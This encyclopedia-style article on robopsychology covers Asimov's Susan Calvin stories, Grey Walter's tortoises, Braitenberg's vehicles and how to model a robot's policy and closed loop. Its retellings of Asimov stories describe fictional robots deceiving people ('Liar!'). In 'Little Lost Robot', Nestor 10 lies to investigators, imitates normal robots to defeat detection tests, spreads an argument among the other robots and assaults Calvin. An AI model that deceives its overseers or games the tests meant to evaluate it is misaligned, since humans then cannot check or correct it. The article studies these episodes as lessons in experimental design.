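# Robopsychology as an empirical science of robot behaviour

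## What robopsychology is, and how Asimov imagined it

Robopsychology is the proposed empirical study of how robots behave in response to what they sense. Its practitioners would put a robot into chosen situations, record what it does, and look for rules that predict what it will do next. They would do this without first having a full account of the robot's machinery. The name comes from the science fiction of Isaac Asimov, whose stories feature a "robopsychologist" named Susan Calvin. Some authors instead use the word for the study of people's reactions to robots.

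Robopsychologists can study quite ordinary robots. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) describes a robot simply as a machine that collects sense data, makes an internal decision based on that data, and sends commands to its actuators, the motors and other parts that move it. The paper acknowledges that real robots are more complicated, but its description is enough to identify the link that robopsychologists study, between the data coming in and the movement going out.

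Suppose a family owns a robot that clears the kitchen table. At breakfast it carries everything to the sink, but at dinner it often leaves the glasses behind, and the family wants to know when this will happen. A *stimulus* is anything in the robot's surroundings or instructions that reaches its sensors and can affect what it does, such as the glasses, the evening sun shining through them, or the words "clear the table". The smell of burnt toast is not a stimulus for a robot with only cameras and a microphone. The robot's *policy* is the rule, programmed or learned, that turns what it has sensed so far into its next action. Because this rule can draw on the past, the robot may respond differently to the same table at different times. Its *internal state* is whatever it carries over from earlier moments that can change its response to the same stimulus. For example, its battery may be low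 by dinner, or it may have stored the fact that a glass slipped from its gripper at lunch.

The family cannot read the policy, so they treat the robot as a *black box*, a system that one studies only through its inputs and outputs. An engineer at the factory who could open the robot, and who tests it from the outside anyway, is treating it as a black box too. (The device in the title of *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* is something else, a recorder that logs a robot's sensor data, decisions and movements.)

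One evening the family pulls down the blind and changes nothing else. If the robot now takes the glasses, sunlight is the most likely cause of the problem. If it doesn't, they can test the battery next by charging it before dinner. A single evening proves little, since the robot may simply be erratic, so they repeat each arrangement many times. They might end up with a rule such as "it misses glasses when the light comes from behind them", which is useful even if nobody ever finds out what in the vision software produces it.

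Some people advocate the same approach for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Research that looks inside these models is often compared to neuroscience, but people also learn how human brains work through empirical psychology. *The case for becoming a black box investigator of language*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for more people to do the equivalent of psychology on the models, finding out how they work "just by looking at their behavior".

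### Susan Calvin's profession

*I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), a collection of linked stories, introduces Calvin as a graduate student who learns to design robot brains on paper and to predict accurately how they would respond to given stimuli. In 2008 she takes her doctorate and joins the manufacturer, U.S. Robots, as a "Robopsychologist". Asimov explains little about the "positronic" brains beyond describing them as spongy globes of platinum and iridium, governed by a great deal of mathematics that he leaves unstated.

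That training runs from a brain's design to its behaviour, but in the stories Calvin mostly has to work from behaviour back to design. "Liar!", which first appeared in May 1941, concerns a robot that can read minds, though nobody meant to build one. The research director assigns a technician to search the assembly line, where a single brain takes 75,234 operations, for the one that went wrong. Calvin, whom the book text calls the plant's "robo-psychologist", must "study the robot itself and work backward". The reason for its behaviour comes out after it has fooled her badly. It may not hurt anyone, and it can see in people's minds what would hurt them, so it tells each person what that person hopes to hear. Nobody ever finds the faulty operation. Much of Calvin's early evidence came from conversation with the robot, which the fault had made unreliable.

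The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Isaac Asimov* page takes a 1941 quotation for the word "robotics" from the same story. "Robotics" became the name of an industry, while "robopsychology" is used less widely. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wanted it as a book title. He said, in an introduction to some chapters left out of *The Turing Option*, the novel he wrote with Harry Harrison, that he planned to use the rest of the material elsewhere and that Asimov's term was the only title that seemed right. Discover's *I, Robopsychologist, Part 1*, whose author claims robopsychology as a job, defines it loosely as the study of the personality and behaviour of intelligent machines. *Hacking with God* (2020) calls for a real discipline with psychology's goals that studies machines instead of humans.

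### Competing drives in "Runaround"

Asimov made his investigators' work much easier by building rules into the robots. The Three Laws of Robotics are ranked by authority. First, a robot may not harm a human being, or stand by while one comes to harm. Second, it must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law. Third, it must protect itself, unless that would break either of the other two. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Law of Robotics* entry lists "Liar!" as a forerunner. In that story, a character states only that robots may not injure people, even under orders. All three laws appear together in *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), where a stranded engineer lists them.

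The engineer, Powell, is on Mercury with his partner Donovan, and the equipment that shields them from the sun is failing. They need selenium to repair it, and have sent a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back. Donovan tracks its radio signal for two hours and marks its positions on a map. The marks form a rough circle around the pool, and Speedy has gone round four times.

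Powell asks what exactly Donovan said to the robot. It was a routine request with no urgency in it, so the drive to obey is weak. Speedy is also a very expensive model, and its makers have strengthened the Third Law to keep it out of danger. And something near the pool, Powell reasons, must threaten robots. His guess is carbon monoxide seeping up from volcanic rock, which would attack the iron in Speedy's body. Asimov's characters talk of "potentials" in the robot's brain, and the argument goes easily into symbols. Let *O* be the strength of the drive to obey, which is the same wherever Speedy stands. Let *D*(*r*) be the strength of the drive to avoid danger, which grows as the distance *r* from the pool shrinks. Where *O* is the larger, Speedy advances, and where *D*(*r*) is the larger, it retreats. The two cancel at the distance *r\** for which

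*D*(*r\**) = *O*,

and the points at that distance from the pool make a circle.

This hypothesis can be tested because it implies what should happen when one of the quantities changes. Donovan suggests raising *D*. The men have two old robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated, onto the ground behind Speedy. Speedy backs away from the gas and comes toward them, then returns to its old circle as the gas drifts off. The plan fails as a rescue, but the result supports the theory. More danger should produce a larger *r\** only while the danger lasts, and Powell realises too late that he could have worked this out beforehand. A more careful experimenter would also have thrown a jar of something harmless, to check that Speedy was not just avoiding a cloud of dust.

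Powell then looks for a stimulus that neither drive can outweigh. He walks out into the sun, beyond the point of safe return, and calls out that he is dying. The First Law overrides both drives, and Speedy carries him into the shade. The antique robot he rode out on also starts toward him, although its makers built it never to move without a rider and Powell orders it to stay back.

The story leaves two questions unanswered that matter in real work. After the rescue, Speedy fetches selenium from a different pool in 42 minutes, this time under orders to get it at all costs. Because both the pool and the order have changed, the errand cannot show how much of the trouble came from the casual order and how much from the gas. The balance of drives also doesn't explain why Speedy keeps running round the circle, since standing still on it would satisfy the equation just as well. Powell, who says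 he is no specialist, suggests that the stalemate has put half the paths in the robot's brain out of order.

In "Catch That Rabbit", from 1944, Powell and Donovan run something closer to a controlled test. A mining robot called Dave directs six smaller robots, and in emergencies it sometimes stops work and marches them about in strange formations. It returns to normal when people arrive, which makes the fault hard to study. The two men look for a specific order that triggers the fault, but Powell eventually suspects the type of order that must go to all six robots at once, so he shoots one of them. Dave recovers with only five to direct, and the engineers now need to check only the circuits that work harder for six robots than for five.

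### "Little Lost Robot" as an experiment

SF Encyclopedia classes "Little Lost Robot" (March 1947) as Asimov's first story about a sinister robot. The story also describes in detail a research programme that keeps going wrong.

At Hyper Base, a research base on an asteroid, the staff sometimes work for short periods in weak gamma radiation. Ordinary robots made this impossible because the First Law forbids them to stand by while a person comes to harm. They rushed in to pull the technicians out, and stronger fields destroyed their brains on the way. The government ordered a few NS-2 robots with a shortened First Law, which forbids them to harm a person but does not require them to prevent harm from other causes. A physicist named Gerald Black loses his temper with one of them, Nestor 10, and tells it to go and lose itself. A cargo ship that arrived with sixty-two ordinary NS-2 robots then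 turns out to hold sixty-three. The robots look alike and carry no serial numbers, and all of them deny having worked at the base.

Calvin begins with the stimulus, which is what Black said to the robot. He at first reports a mild version, and she makes him repeat the whole tirade, including the insults, in the original tone of voice, because in such cases "a word, a gesture, an emphasis may be everything". The detail affects her predictions, since the robot will go to great lengths to carry out an order shouted by the person with most authority over it.

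Next she interviews all sixty-three robots over five hours, asking each the same questions in the same neutral manner while a hidden recorder runs. The hypothesis is that an altered brain will show in the wording or timing of the answers. Peter Bogert, the company's mathematician, lists the deviations in wording, graphs the response times, and finds everything within the normal range. Better statistics could not have fixed the interviews, because the one robot of interest was under orders to hide and was already lying. Bogert would like finer methods, but Calvin refuses to rely on them and insists on a difference so large that anyone can see it.

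Her instinct is sound. If an ordinary robot has one chance in a hundred of producing an odd-looking graph, the chance that at least one of sixty-two ordinary robots will do so is 1 − 0.99<sup>62</sup>, or about 46 per cent. Anyone who relied on a small irregularity would quite likely pick the wrong robot, and Nestor 10 would leave with the ship.

So she tests the First Law itself. A man sits in a chair while a heavy weight drops toward him, and a beam knocks the weight aside at the last moment. The robots watch from a ring of wooden cells, and photocells five feet in front of them register any movement. Ordinary robots must jump to save the man. Nestor 10 can stay where it is, and even if it chooses to jump, Bogert expects surprise to make it start late the first time. The weight falls ten times, and all sixty-three robots jump every time. Their reaction times shorten with practice along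 the usual curve.

The test was flawed because the altered robot could choose to jump even though it did not have to, and in Asimov's robots a voluntary movement is about as fast as a forced one. Once the altered robot knew how ordinary robots would behave, it could copy them. Repeating the drop only gave ten measurements of the same ambiguous response.

Calvin then tries to make it too dangerous for Nestor 10 to copy the other robots. She has high-tension cables laid between the robots and the man, and tells the robots in advance that touching a cable will kill them, though a relay will in fact cut the current. The First Law outranks self-preservation, so the ordinary robots should still run to save the man. Nestor 10 has no duty to rescue anybody and no order to move, so the Third Law should force it to stay seated. The design is a clear improvement because it predicts a forced response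 from both kinds of robot, which leaves Nestor 10 no way to fake the others' behaviour. The weight drops once, and none of the sixty-three robots moves.

Calvin questions the robots again, and one after another they give the same explanation. A robot that died on the way could not save the man, but if it stayed alive it might save somebody else another day. When she asks one robot whether it thought of this itself, it says no. The robots had been talking the night before and "one of us" had the idea, but it does not know which one.

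The robots were housed together and could discuss the warning about the cables, so the sixty-two ordinary robots were no longer separate subjects. They had adopted the same argument, and their sixty-two responses gave little more evidence than one. Calvin's prediction was also flawed, because she had treated the First Law as a reflex, when what it requires depends on what a robot believes would help. She concludes that Nestor 10 planted the argument. This is likely, but the interviews cannot establish it, because an ordinary robot might have thought of it unaided. Keeping the robots apart would have helped settle the question. Calvin asks for this, but the general in command says he has nowhere to put them.

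Both failed tests relied on the First Law, and Nestor 10 knew precisely how its own version differed from the ordinary one. Calvin rescues the investigation by asking whether anything else sets it apart. NS-2 robots leave the factory without any knowledge of "etheric physics", the technicians' field, and the robots at the base learn it from the staff. Unlike Nestor 10, the ordinary robots on the cargo ship have not been taught it, so they can detect radiation but cannot tell one type from another.

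Bogert suggests quizzing the robots on wavelengths. Calvin refuses because Nestor 10 could pretend ignorance and would then be on its guard. She wants the robot to reveal its knowledge by what it does. In a separate interview with scripted questions, each robot is told that a person will again be in danger, that gamma rays, which kill robots instantly, will lie in between, and that if it detects them it may as well stay in its seat. The radiation will really be infrared, which is harmless. An ordinary robot will detect something, take it for gamma rays and sit still. The robots have already accepted that there is no sense in dying on the way to a rescue. That reasoning ruined the previous test, and this one relies on it. Nestor 10 will recognise infrared, so it should conclude that the path is safe, expect the others to run under the First Law, and run too so as not to stand out.

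The procedure is also stricter. No robot speaks to another between its interview and the test, and the cells are closed off from each other. Cameras film every robot. Calvin takes the chair herself, facing the robots that had seemed slightly odd in the earlier rounds, while Bogert watches the opposite side. When the weight drops, one robot gets up, takes two steps and stops.

Calvin calls the robot forward by name. It comes reluctantly, saying that it has been told to be lost and that nobody must find it, and then its arm forces her to the ground. Black floods the room with gamma rays for five seconds, which destroys the robot. Calvin can be sure she found the right robot because of what it said. Its two steps in a single trial would have been weak evidence on their own, since an ordinary robot that had misunderstood the warning might have done the same.

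The test shows that Nestor 10 could tell infrared from gamma rays and briefly overlooked that the other robots could not. Calvin attributes this lapse to vanity. She says Nestor 10 needed to believe that robots were superior to people, and for a moment could not bear to remember that humans had taught it about radiation. The test does not establish that motive, since people make the same mistake daily without feeling superior. Assuming the motive helped Calvin devise the experiment, but the result would have been the same if Nestor 10 had not been vain.

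### What Calvin has to work with

Calvin has help that a real investigator would not get, starting with her knowledge of the laws. Before the first weight falls, she knows the robots' highest rules, their order of precedence, and which clause is missing from Nestor 10, so she can derive a prediction for each group. The family with the table-clearing robot knows none of this and has to guess the rules from the robot's behaviour. Even with her knowledge of the laws, Calvin's predictions fail twice.

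She also has a mathematical theory of the robot brain. Bogert knows what curve the reaction times of a normal NS-2 should follow, and he can calculate from an altered brain's design how stable it will be. Yet in "Escape!", another story in the collection, Calvin tells her colleagues that robot psychology is "far from perfect", though one can discuss it in qualitative terms. Webb (2000), in *What does robotics offer animal behavior*, wrote that real roboticists still had no overall theory of how to build a machine that would behave in a given way, only an assortment of mechanisms that they could adapt to one task or another. Without such a theory there is no standard curve to compare a robot's responses with, so the investigator has to establish by measurement what counts as normal.

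The subjects, sixty-two factory-fresh robots with identical brains and no history, also make an unusually good comparison group. A laboratory with one or two robots of a given model has no such group, and if it has two, they may differ in wear, camera calibration or software version.

She also has nearly complete access. She can consult the record of a robot's original mental make-up, cross-examine the last person who spoke to it, and have a hall of cells built for a single test while all other work at the base stops. The gaps in her access come from the people around her. U.S. Robots kept the altered First Law secret from her, its own head psychologist, until she arrived, and Bogert refuses to show her his stability analysis. An investigator outside the manufacturer can expect more such refusals, about the training data and control software as well as the design, and may not be allowed to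 run a test that could wreck the robot.

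## Roboticists who study their own machines as behavioural scientists

Investigators who build their own robots escape most of these refusals, because they have the circuit diagram or the code and any machine they wreck in a test is their own. They still need to watch the robot as one watches an animal, mainly because a diagram shows what each part does, but the robot's behaviour also depends on its body and on the room around it.

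### Grey Walter's tortoises

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, studied the electrical activity of the brain for most of his career. He estimated that a brain had ten billion units and saw no practical way to build a model with that many, so he wondered whether a few richly connected units could produce complicated behaviour. To test the idea, he built two small three-wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, in a workshop at home in 1948 and 1949, with help from his wife Vivian. He called them tortoises and gave them the mock species name *Machina speculatrix* because they explored.

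In *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to his book *The Living Brain*, Walter (1953) counted two receptors, two nerve cells and two effectors in the robot. One receptor is a photocell that always points the same way as the front wheel. The other is a switch that closes when something pushes or tilts the shell. The "nerve cells" are radio valves that amplify the photocell's signal, and the effectors are two motors, one to drive the front wheel and one to steer it round and round.

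| Stimulus | Steering motor | Driving motor | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no light | Full speed | Half speed | Wanders in loops while the photocell sweeps the room |
| Moderate light | Off | Full speed | Runs roughly toward the light |
| Bright light | Half speed | Full speed | Swerves away |
| Push or tilt of the shell | Alternates between full and half | Alternates between half and full | Turns and shoves until it is free |

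Walter explained the results in typed notes from about 1960, which Holland first printed in full in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003). When light stops the steering, the wheel stays at its current angle, so the tortoise usually drifts off course, loses the light and starts scanning again. Each correction points it more directly at the lamp. If lightweight objects stand in its way, it pushes them aside and sometimes ends up lining them neatly against the wall, although no part of the circuit is designed for tidying. When it is midway between two equal lamps, it goes to one and later to the other, because the turning photocell always detects one of them first.

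The most famous report concerns the tortoise's small headlamp, which goes out whenever light stops the steering motor. In front of a mirror, the photocell picks up the lamp's reflection, which stops the steering and turns off the lamp. Once the reflection is gone, both come back on. Walter wrote in 1950 that the tortoise "flickers and jigs" at the mirror so distinctively that a biologist who saw an animal do the same could justifiably credit it with recognising itself.

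To record the tortoises' paths, Walter's household fixed candles to their backs and photographed them in long exposures, so each flame drew a line across the picture. Holland compared the surviving photographs with the circuit. They clearly show the looping exploration, the straight runs toward light, and Elsie finding her way into a lit hutch. But the mirror photograph shows a regular back-and-forth track, unlike the tangled one in Walter's published drawing. The candle was much brighter than the headlamp and never went out, so Elsie was probably responding to the candle added to record her path, approaching its reflection, bumping into the glass and backing off. The caption to another picture describes her chasing the reflection of her own candle in a polished fire-screen.

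Other captions also went beyond the evidence. One photograph, titled "Search for an Optimum", shows Elsie circling a lamp at a distance, as if the brightness had repelled her. Holland points out that she would have left much the same track if she had lost sight of the lamp and begun scanning again. Walter also designed the tortoises to recharge themselves. A run-down battery would weaken the amplifier so that the bright lamp in the hutch no longer repelled them, and they would go in to the charger and come out when full. Holland found no record of the whole cycle working, and Walter admitted that most of the tortoises would run down first. A BBC newsreel shows Elsie heading straight home, but somebody had almost certainly disabled her steering for the shot.

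In 1995 a team built two working replicas, Ninja and Amy, based on a surviving tortoise from a later batch. In *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, his website at the University of the West of England, Holland is confident that they reproduce the original behaviour accurately. The replicas are good evidence of what the circuit can do, but weaker evidence of what Elsie did in 1949, because her motors and shell were different. The replicas have modern motors because the old ones kept needing skilled repair.

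Walter had also considered how much anyone could learn by watching. He imagined a brain of two cells, A and B, each producing its own kind of behaviour. An observer could tell whether neither cell was active, only A, only B, or both independently. But if one cell was driving the other, the observer would have to interfere with the brain to find out which one was driving.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

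Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist, pursued the same problem with imaginary machines in *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984). One kind of vehicle has a light sensor at each front corner and two wheels, each with its own motor. The builder can wire each sensor to the motor on the same side or the opposite side, and can choose whether light speeds the motors up or slows them down.

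Let *s*<sub>L</sub> and *s*<sub>R</sub> be the light readings on the left and right, *v*<sub>L</sub> and *v*<sub>R</sub> the wheel speeds, and *v*<sub>0</sub> the speed in the dark. The number *k* is positive if light speeds the motors up and negative if it slows them. With straight wires,

*v*<sub>L</sub> = *v*<sub>0</sub> + *k s*<sub>L</sub> and *v*<sub>R</sub> = *v*<sub>0</sub> + *k s*<sub>R</sub>.

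A vehicle turns toward its slower wheel, so it turns left when *v*<sub>R</sub> − *v*<sub>L</sub> = *k*(*s*<sub>R</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>) is positive. If a lamp stands to the left, *s*<sub>L</sub> is the larger reading, so the vehicle turns toward the lamp when *k* is negative and away from it when *k* is positive. Crossing the wires swaps the two readings and reverses both results.

| | Light speeds the motors up | Light slows the motors down |
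|---|---|---|
| Straight wires | Turns away from the lamp, fastest when close to it | Turns toward the lamp and comes to rest near it |
| Crossed wires | Turns toward the lamp and charges at it | Slows near the lamp, turns away and leaves |

Braitenberg gave these vehicles names such as fear, aggression and love, while insisting that they contained nothing their builder had not put there.

In *Promoting scientific thinking with robots*, Carbajal, Assaf and Benker (2011) built the "love" vehicle, in which each light sensor is wired to the motor on its own side and more light slows that motor. The sensors read from 0 in the dark to 1023 in bright light, and the program converts each reading into a motor speed from 255 down to 0. If the left sensor reads 600 and the right one 400, the left wheel turns at a speed of about 105 and the right wheel at about 155, so the robot swings left. Once it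 faces the lamp, the readings match and it rolls straight ahead, more and more slowly.

### Is it harder to analyse a machine than to invent one?

Braitenberg thought that anyone could easily invent such machines but would struggle to work out their mechanism from outside, which he called the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. *Emergent complexity* (Chialvo, 2008) quotes his reason, which is that an inventor can follow a straightforward path from the parts to the behaviour, while an analyst has to search for the way. In another passage, quoted for a cognitive science class in Swarthmore's *Lab 4* (2007), he added that nobody can identify the mechanism exactly without opening the box, since "there are always many different mechanisms with identical behavior". He also thought that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

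His own vehicles make a fair first test. An observer who notes only that a vehicle turns toward the lamp can narrow the four possible wirings to two. Noting whether it also speeds up or slows down on the way leaves one. Analysis is therefore easy for someone who already has the list of possible wirings, and most of the difficulty is in thinking of the right candidates.

Carbajal and colleagues gave their robot to mechatronics students, mostly in their third year, without explaining how it worked. Groups of three or four watched it follow a light, proposed the simplest controller they could think of, and devised an experiment to test it. The teachers even advised them to concentrate on the sensors. Several students revised their models unprompted when a prediction failed, but no group found the wiring or an equivalent, and the groups tended to propose complicated schemes. One group came fairly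 close with a feedback controller more elaborate than the real one.

This result fits what Braitenberg said about difficulty and overestimating complexity. However, it comes from one class with limited time, and nobody asked a similar class to invent a light-following robot, so it cannot show that inventing one would have been easier. The students were also learning to design controllers, and may have thought of the kind they already knew.

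Motz, Goldstein and Smith (2012), in *Understanding Behaviour from the Ground Up*, saw something similar in an introductory psychology course. They showed the class a Lego robot called SAM, which sought light and avoided obstacles using three simple rules. Before learning the rules, students described it as "confused", "happy" and "afraid" of the dark. This is weaker evidence that people overestimate complexity, because SAM had large round eyes that served only to make it look like a creature, and people could reasonably describe a light-seeking robot as "afraid of the dark" whatever they believed about how it worked.

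Computers can do some of the work of analysing a robot's behaviour. *Turing learning (2016)* presents an algorithm that inferred the behaviour of swarms of physical robots. In simulation, it succeeded even when the structure of the robots' controller was unknown, and it could also infer a feature of their bodies that determined their field of view. The results suggest that analysis of simple robots is often feasible, given enough computation, but a rule that reproduces a robot's behaviour may still differ from the rule inside it. This matters for prediction only when the robot meets a situation in which the two rules would produce different behaviour.

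### Behaviour-based robotics

Inventing is also difficult because inventors often do not know what they have invented. Braitenberg acknowledged that his machines' behaviour often went beyond what he had planned. *Robots as Powerful Allies for the Study of Embodied Cognition (2018)* explains that the mechanisms are simple and deterministic, but contact with a noisy world produces patterns that are hard to predict.

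The same paper traces a line from Walter through Braitenberg to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In two 1991 papers, "Intelligence without representation" and "Intelligence without reason", Brooks proposed *behaviour-based robotics*, in which simple rules link sensing closely to action. He was attacking the view of most artificial intelligence researchers, who had treated intelligence as reasoning over internal symbols and the body as a mere interface. Holland counts the tortoises as the first behaviour-based robots. While a tortoise's shell is touching something, its circuit cannot respond to light, so the robot works its way clear of the obstacle, without planning a detour, before it heads for the lamp again.

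A designer who works this way has to watch the finished robot, because much of its behaviour is not written into the program. Oudeyer (2010), in *On the Impact of Robotics in Behavioral and Cognitive Sciences*, describes the Didabots, small wheeled robots with two sensors that detect obstacles within five centimetres. Two versions had the same controller, but one had both sensors on the "nose" and the other had one on each "cheek". In an arena full of cubes, the robots with cheek sensors gathered the cubes into clusters, although their code contained no instruction to do so. A cube straight ahead falls between those sensors, so the robot keeps pushing it until something at the side makes it turn.

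Motz and colleagues got a similar result when teams of students built different bodies around the same program. Some of the robots seemed "smart" and others "dumb" and in constant need of rescue, though they differed only in how they moved and where their sensors were. Anyone who tried to infer the program from one robot's behaviour could easily have mistaken effects of its body for effects of the program.

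### Three uses of the comparison with animals

Roboticists who compare their work to the study of animals may mean that they borrow designs from animals, use robots to test theories about animals, or study robots for their own sake. Only the third kind of work is robopsychology.

An early machine shows how easily these purposes mix. Oudeyer relates that in 1912 the engineers John Hammond Jr. and Benjamin Miessner built an "Electric dog" that steered toward light. They hoped to build torpedoes that would home in on searchlights. They had borrowed the design from the biologist Jacques Loeb, who held that light falling on one side of a moth makes the muscles on that side work harder. Loeb then cited the machine as support for his theory. It showed that such a simple mechanism could produce this behaviour, but not that moths use it. A robopsychologist would have wanted to know about the dog itself,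 for instance how faint a light it would follow or what it did when there were two lights.

Roboticists still borrow from animal behaviour. *Beyond Tasks (2026)* calls for "ethological robot agents", after ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. It proposes studying where animals rest, which paths they take and what makes them curious, then reproducing such behaviour in robots with modern learning methods. The paper uses ethology mostly to study animals rather than robots.

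Other researchers use robots to test theories about animals. Webb describes a robot cricket that finds a male cricket by his song, and warns that researchers doing this kind of work sometimes draw unjustified conclusions from inaccurate models and too little testing. Oudeyer gives the example of biologists who suspected that bees steer by how fast the scene moves past each eye. Robots with simple reflexes of this kind stayed in the middle of a corridor much as bees do, but sometimes had trouble near surfaces without texture. The researchers concluded that bees need more than reflexes. A robopsychologist could have run the same trials and concluded only that this robot is unreliable near blank walls.

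The roboticist Alan Winfield is one of these researchers. He told Nautilus, in *Robots Show Us Who We Are*, that he is a "scientist engineer" who cares little about robots' practical uses, and that he sees a robot as "a microscope" for studying intelligence, evolution, life and culture.

Clear statements about studying robots for their own sake are rarer, and several come from classrooms. Carbajal and colleagues had their students treat the robot as "an alien creature", and likened the exercise to ethological research. De Leeuw and Livingston, in *Virtual Behavior-Based (or Bottom-Up) Robotics Lab*, offer an exercise in "robo-ethology", in which a student observes a robot as an ethologist would, then designs a hierarchy of behaviours to reproduce what it did. Among researchers, Smithers (1995) addressed how to measure what robots do in *On Quantitative Performance Measures of Robot Behaviour*,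 and Kurt Konolige used the phrase "experimental robot psychology". These remarks are too few and too scattered over the decades to amount to a movement. Walter fits only in part, because he built the tortoises to test an idea about nervous systems. Holland's later investigation of Elsie's tracks is closer to robopsychology than anything Walter said about them, because Holland wanted to know what that machine had done and which mechanism had produced it.

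### Two people who took the title

Joanne Pransky proclaimed herself the "World's First Robotic Psychiatrist" in 1986. In *The 'Robotic Psychiatrist' Answers*, a 2004 Slashdot interview, she called the title tongue-in-cheek and said she was neither a scientist nor an engineer. She had a degree in child development and had sold computers to small businesses, where she saw how badly people coped with new machines. She later worked for a maker of industrial robots for ten years. She wanted to educate the public and expected robotic psychiatry in her lifetime to consist of preparing humans for robots, but she hoped for robot patients that she could talk to and observe in their surroundings, as Susan Calvin does. Asimov, whom she met in 1989, called her the "Real Susan Calvin" in writing.

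Andrea Kuszewski, who wrote the Discover article, came to the job from behaviour therapy with autistic children. At Syntience, a research laboratory in San Francisco, she worked on a program that was supposed to learn the meaning of language by reading books. She wrote that when the program's learning slowed or it began to make errors, the robopsychologist would work out where the process had broken down and change the lesson plan. Like Calvin, she started from faulty behaviour and looked for a cause. But the program had no body, and Kuszewski's main goal was to make machines think and learn like humans, which is closer to teaching than to an empirical science of what robots do.

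### Whether builders make good observers

Kuszewski complained that most people in artificial intelligence discounted psychology. Roboticists rarely have training in the study of behaviour, and the 2019 paper "Machine behaviour" made the same objection about the builders of AI systems. Roboticists may not think to run a control condition, or to have somebody who does not know the expected result score the trials. They also get used to describing machines loosely. Brown tells students in *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, a set of robotics course notes, that engineers generally frown on attributing human traits to machines but that roboticists do it all the time.

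The usual reply is that builders know their machines best, and the tortoise examples partly support this. Holland could say what was wrong with the mirror photograph only because he knew how the headlamp worked, and the mechatronics students, who didn't have the circuit, never worked out the wiring.

The same knowledge can also mislead. Walter knew that his circuit contained a response to dazzling light, and in his caption about an optimum he read that response into a track that does not show it. His training as a physiologist and long record of research did not fully protect him from this mistake. A sensible division of labour would have the builder suggest hypotheses and experiments, and have someone who has not been told what the photographs are supposed to show interpret them.

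Builders also lose much of their advantage when a robot learns its policy from data, since they did not write the rules. A developer of such robots described a shirt-folding test in late 2024 to The Peterman Post. The robot picked up two shirts at once, and the developer assumed the attempt was over. Instead, it laid both on the table, separated them, put one back and folded the other. The developer doubted that anyone watching had expected this, and said that some "detective work" could trace the behaviour to a piece of training data. To test such an explanation, researchers would have to retrain the robot without that data and see whether it still separated two shirts.

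## Describing what a robot senses and what it does

Anyone who ran that test on the shirt-folding robot would first have to decide which situations and which responses count as the same, because the retrained robot would never receive exactly the same camera images or move its arms along exactly the same path again. A rule that links stimuli to behaviour needs units for both, and the investigator has to choose them.

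### The policy as a set of probabilities

Imagine that a robot acts in short steps, several times a second. At step *t* it receives an observation *o*<sub>t</sub>, which holds everything its sensors and instructions deliver at that moment. It then takes an action *a*<sub>t</sub>, such as a set of motor commands. Its policy π gives the probability of each possible action in the light of everything so far:

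π(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, …, *o*<sub>t</sub>).

The same present observation can lead to different actions because the earlier entries differ. Suppose the table-clearing robot picks up a glass with probability 0.95 after a quiet day, but only 0.40 if a glass slipped from its gripper at lunch. An investigator who recorded only the present scene, and watched equally many evenings of each kind, would conclude that the robot picks up the glass about two times in three, which is too low for evenings after a quiet day and too high for the others. The robot may also act differently after identical histories if its policy includes a random choice.

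*Visual Task Identification and Characterisation Using Polynomial Models* (Akanyeti, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2007) describes a robot whose behaviour depended on what it had sensed earlier. The robot followed an orange ball, and one version of its controller used the camera images from the last two seconds. When the ball rolled out of view, the robot tended to keep turning toward the side where it had disappeared, although the camera now showed an empty floor whichever side that was. The effect was unreliable because the controller added up contributions from past images, so a ball that had spent most of its time on the right before leaving on the left could make the robot turn the wrong way.

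### The closed loop

A robot's actions also change what it senses next, an arrangement that engineers call a *closed loop*. *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013) gives equations for the simple case of a robot without memory. In the notation used above, they are

*a*<sub>t</sub> = *K*(*o*<sub>t</sub>) and *o*<sub>t</sub> = *F*(*o*<sub>t−1</sub>, *a*<sub>t−1</sub>) + ξ<sub>t</sub>.

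*K* is the controller. *F* predicts the next observation from the last observation and action, and ξ is the prediction error. Combining the two equations gives *o*<sub>t</sub> = *F*(*o*<sub>t−1</sub>, *K*(*o*<sub>t−1</sub>)) + ξ<sub>t</sub>, so what happens over time depends on *K* and *F* together, and *F* depends on both the robot's body and the room.

For example, suppose *o* is the angle between a robot's heading and a lamp, and the controller always orders a turn of half that angle. If the wheels turn the robot by *V* times the ordered amount, each step multiplies *o* by 1 − 0.5*V*. Robots with this same controller therefore behave differently when *V* differs. On a floor with good grip, *V* is 1, and a robot that starts 40 degrees off goes to 20, then 10, then 5. On a polished floor where *V* is only 0.2, it is still 14 degrees off after ten steps. With wheels so large that *V* is 4,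 the multiplier is −1, and the robot swings between 40 degrees on one side and 40 degrees on the other indefinitely.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, made a similar point about an ant in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). An ant walking home across a beach turns aside for pebbles and steep slopes, so its path would look irregular and complicated on paper. Simon argued that the ant may be quite simple, and that most of the complexity in the path comes from the beach. The path also depends on the ant, since a crab crossing the same beach would leave a different track.

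Kyriacou, Nehmzow and colleagues (2008), in *Accurate Robot Simulation through System Identification*, divide the influences on a robot's behaviour into its hardware, its program and its environment. To build a simulator that would predict one robot's behaviour in one arena, they had the robot explore the arena for about two hours and fitted equations for what its laser would detect from each point on a grid. They doubted that a general-purpose simulator could do this, because real surfaces sometimes produce extreme readings that general assumptions miss. On their account, a description such as "this robot avoids walls" is incomplete unless it also specifies the robot's program and the room it was in.

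### A cup on a table

Choosing the stimulus is harder than it looks. A person looking into the kitchen sees a cup on a table, but the robot receives several hundred thousand numbers for the colours of pixels, a few more for the angles of its joints, and the sentence "pick up the cup". None of the pixels is labelled as part of a cup.

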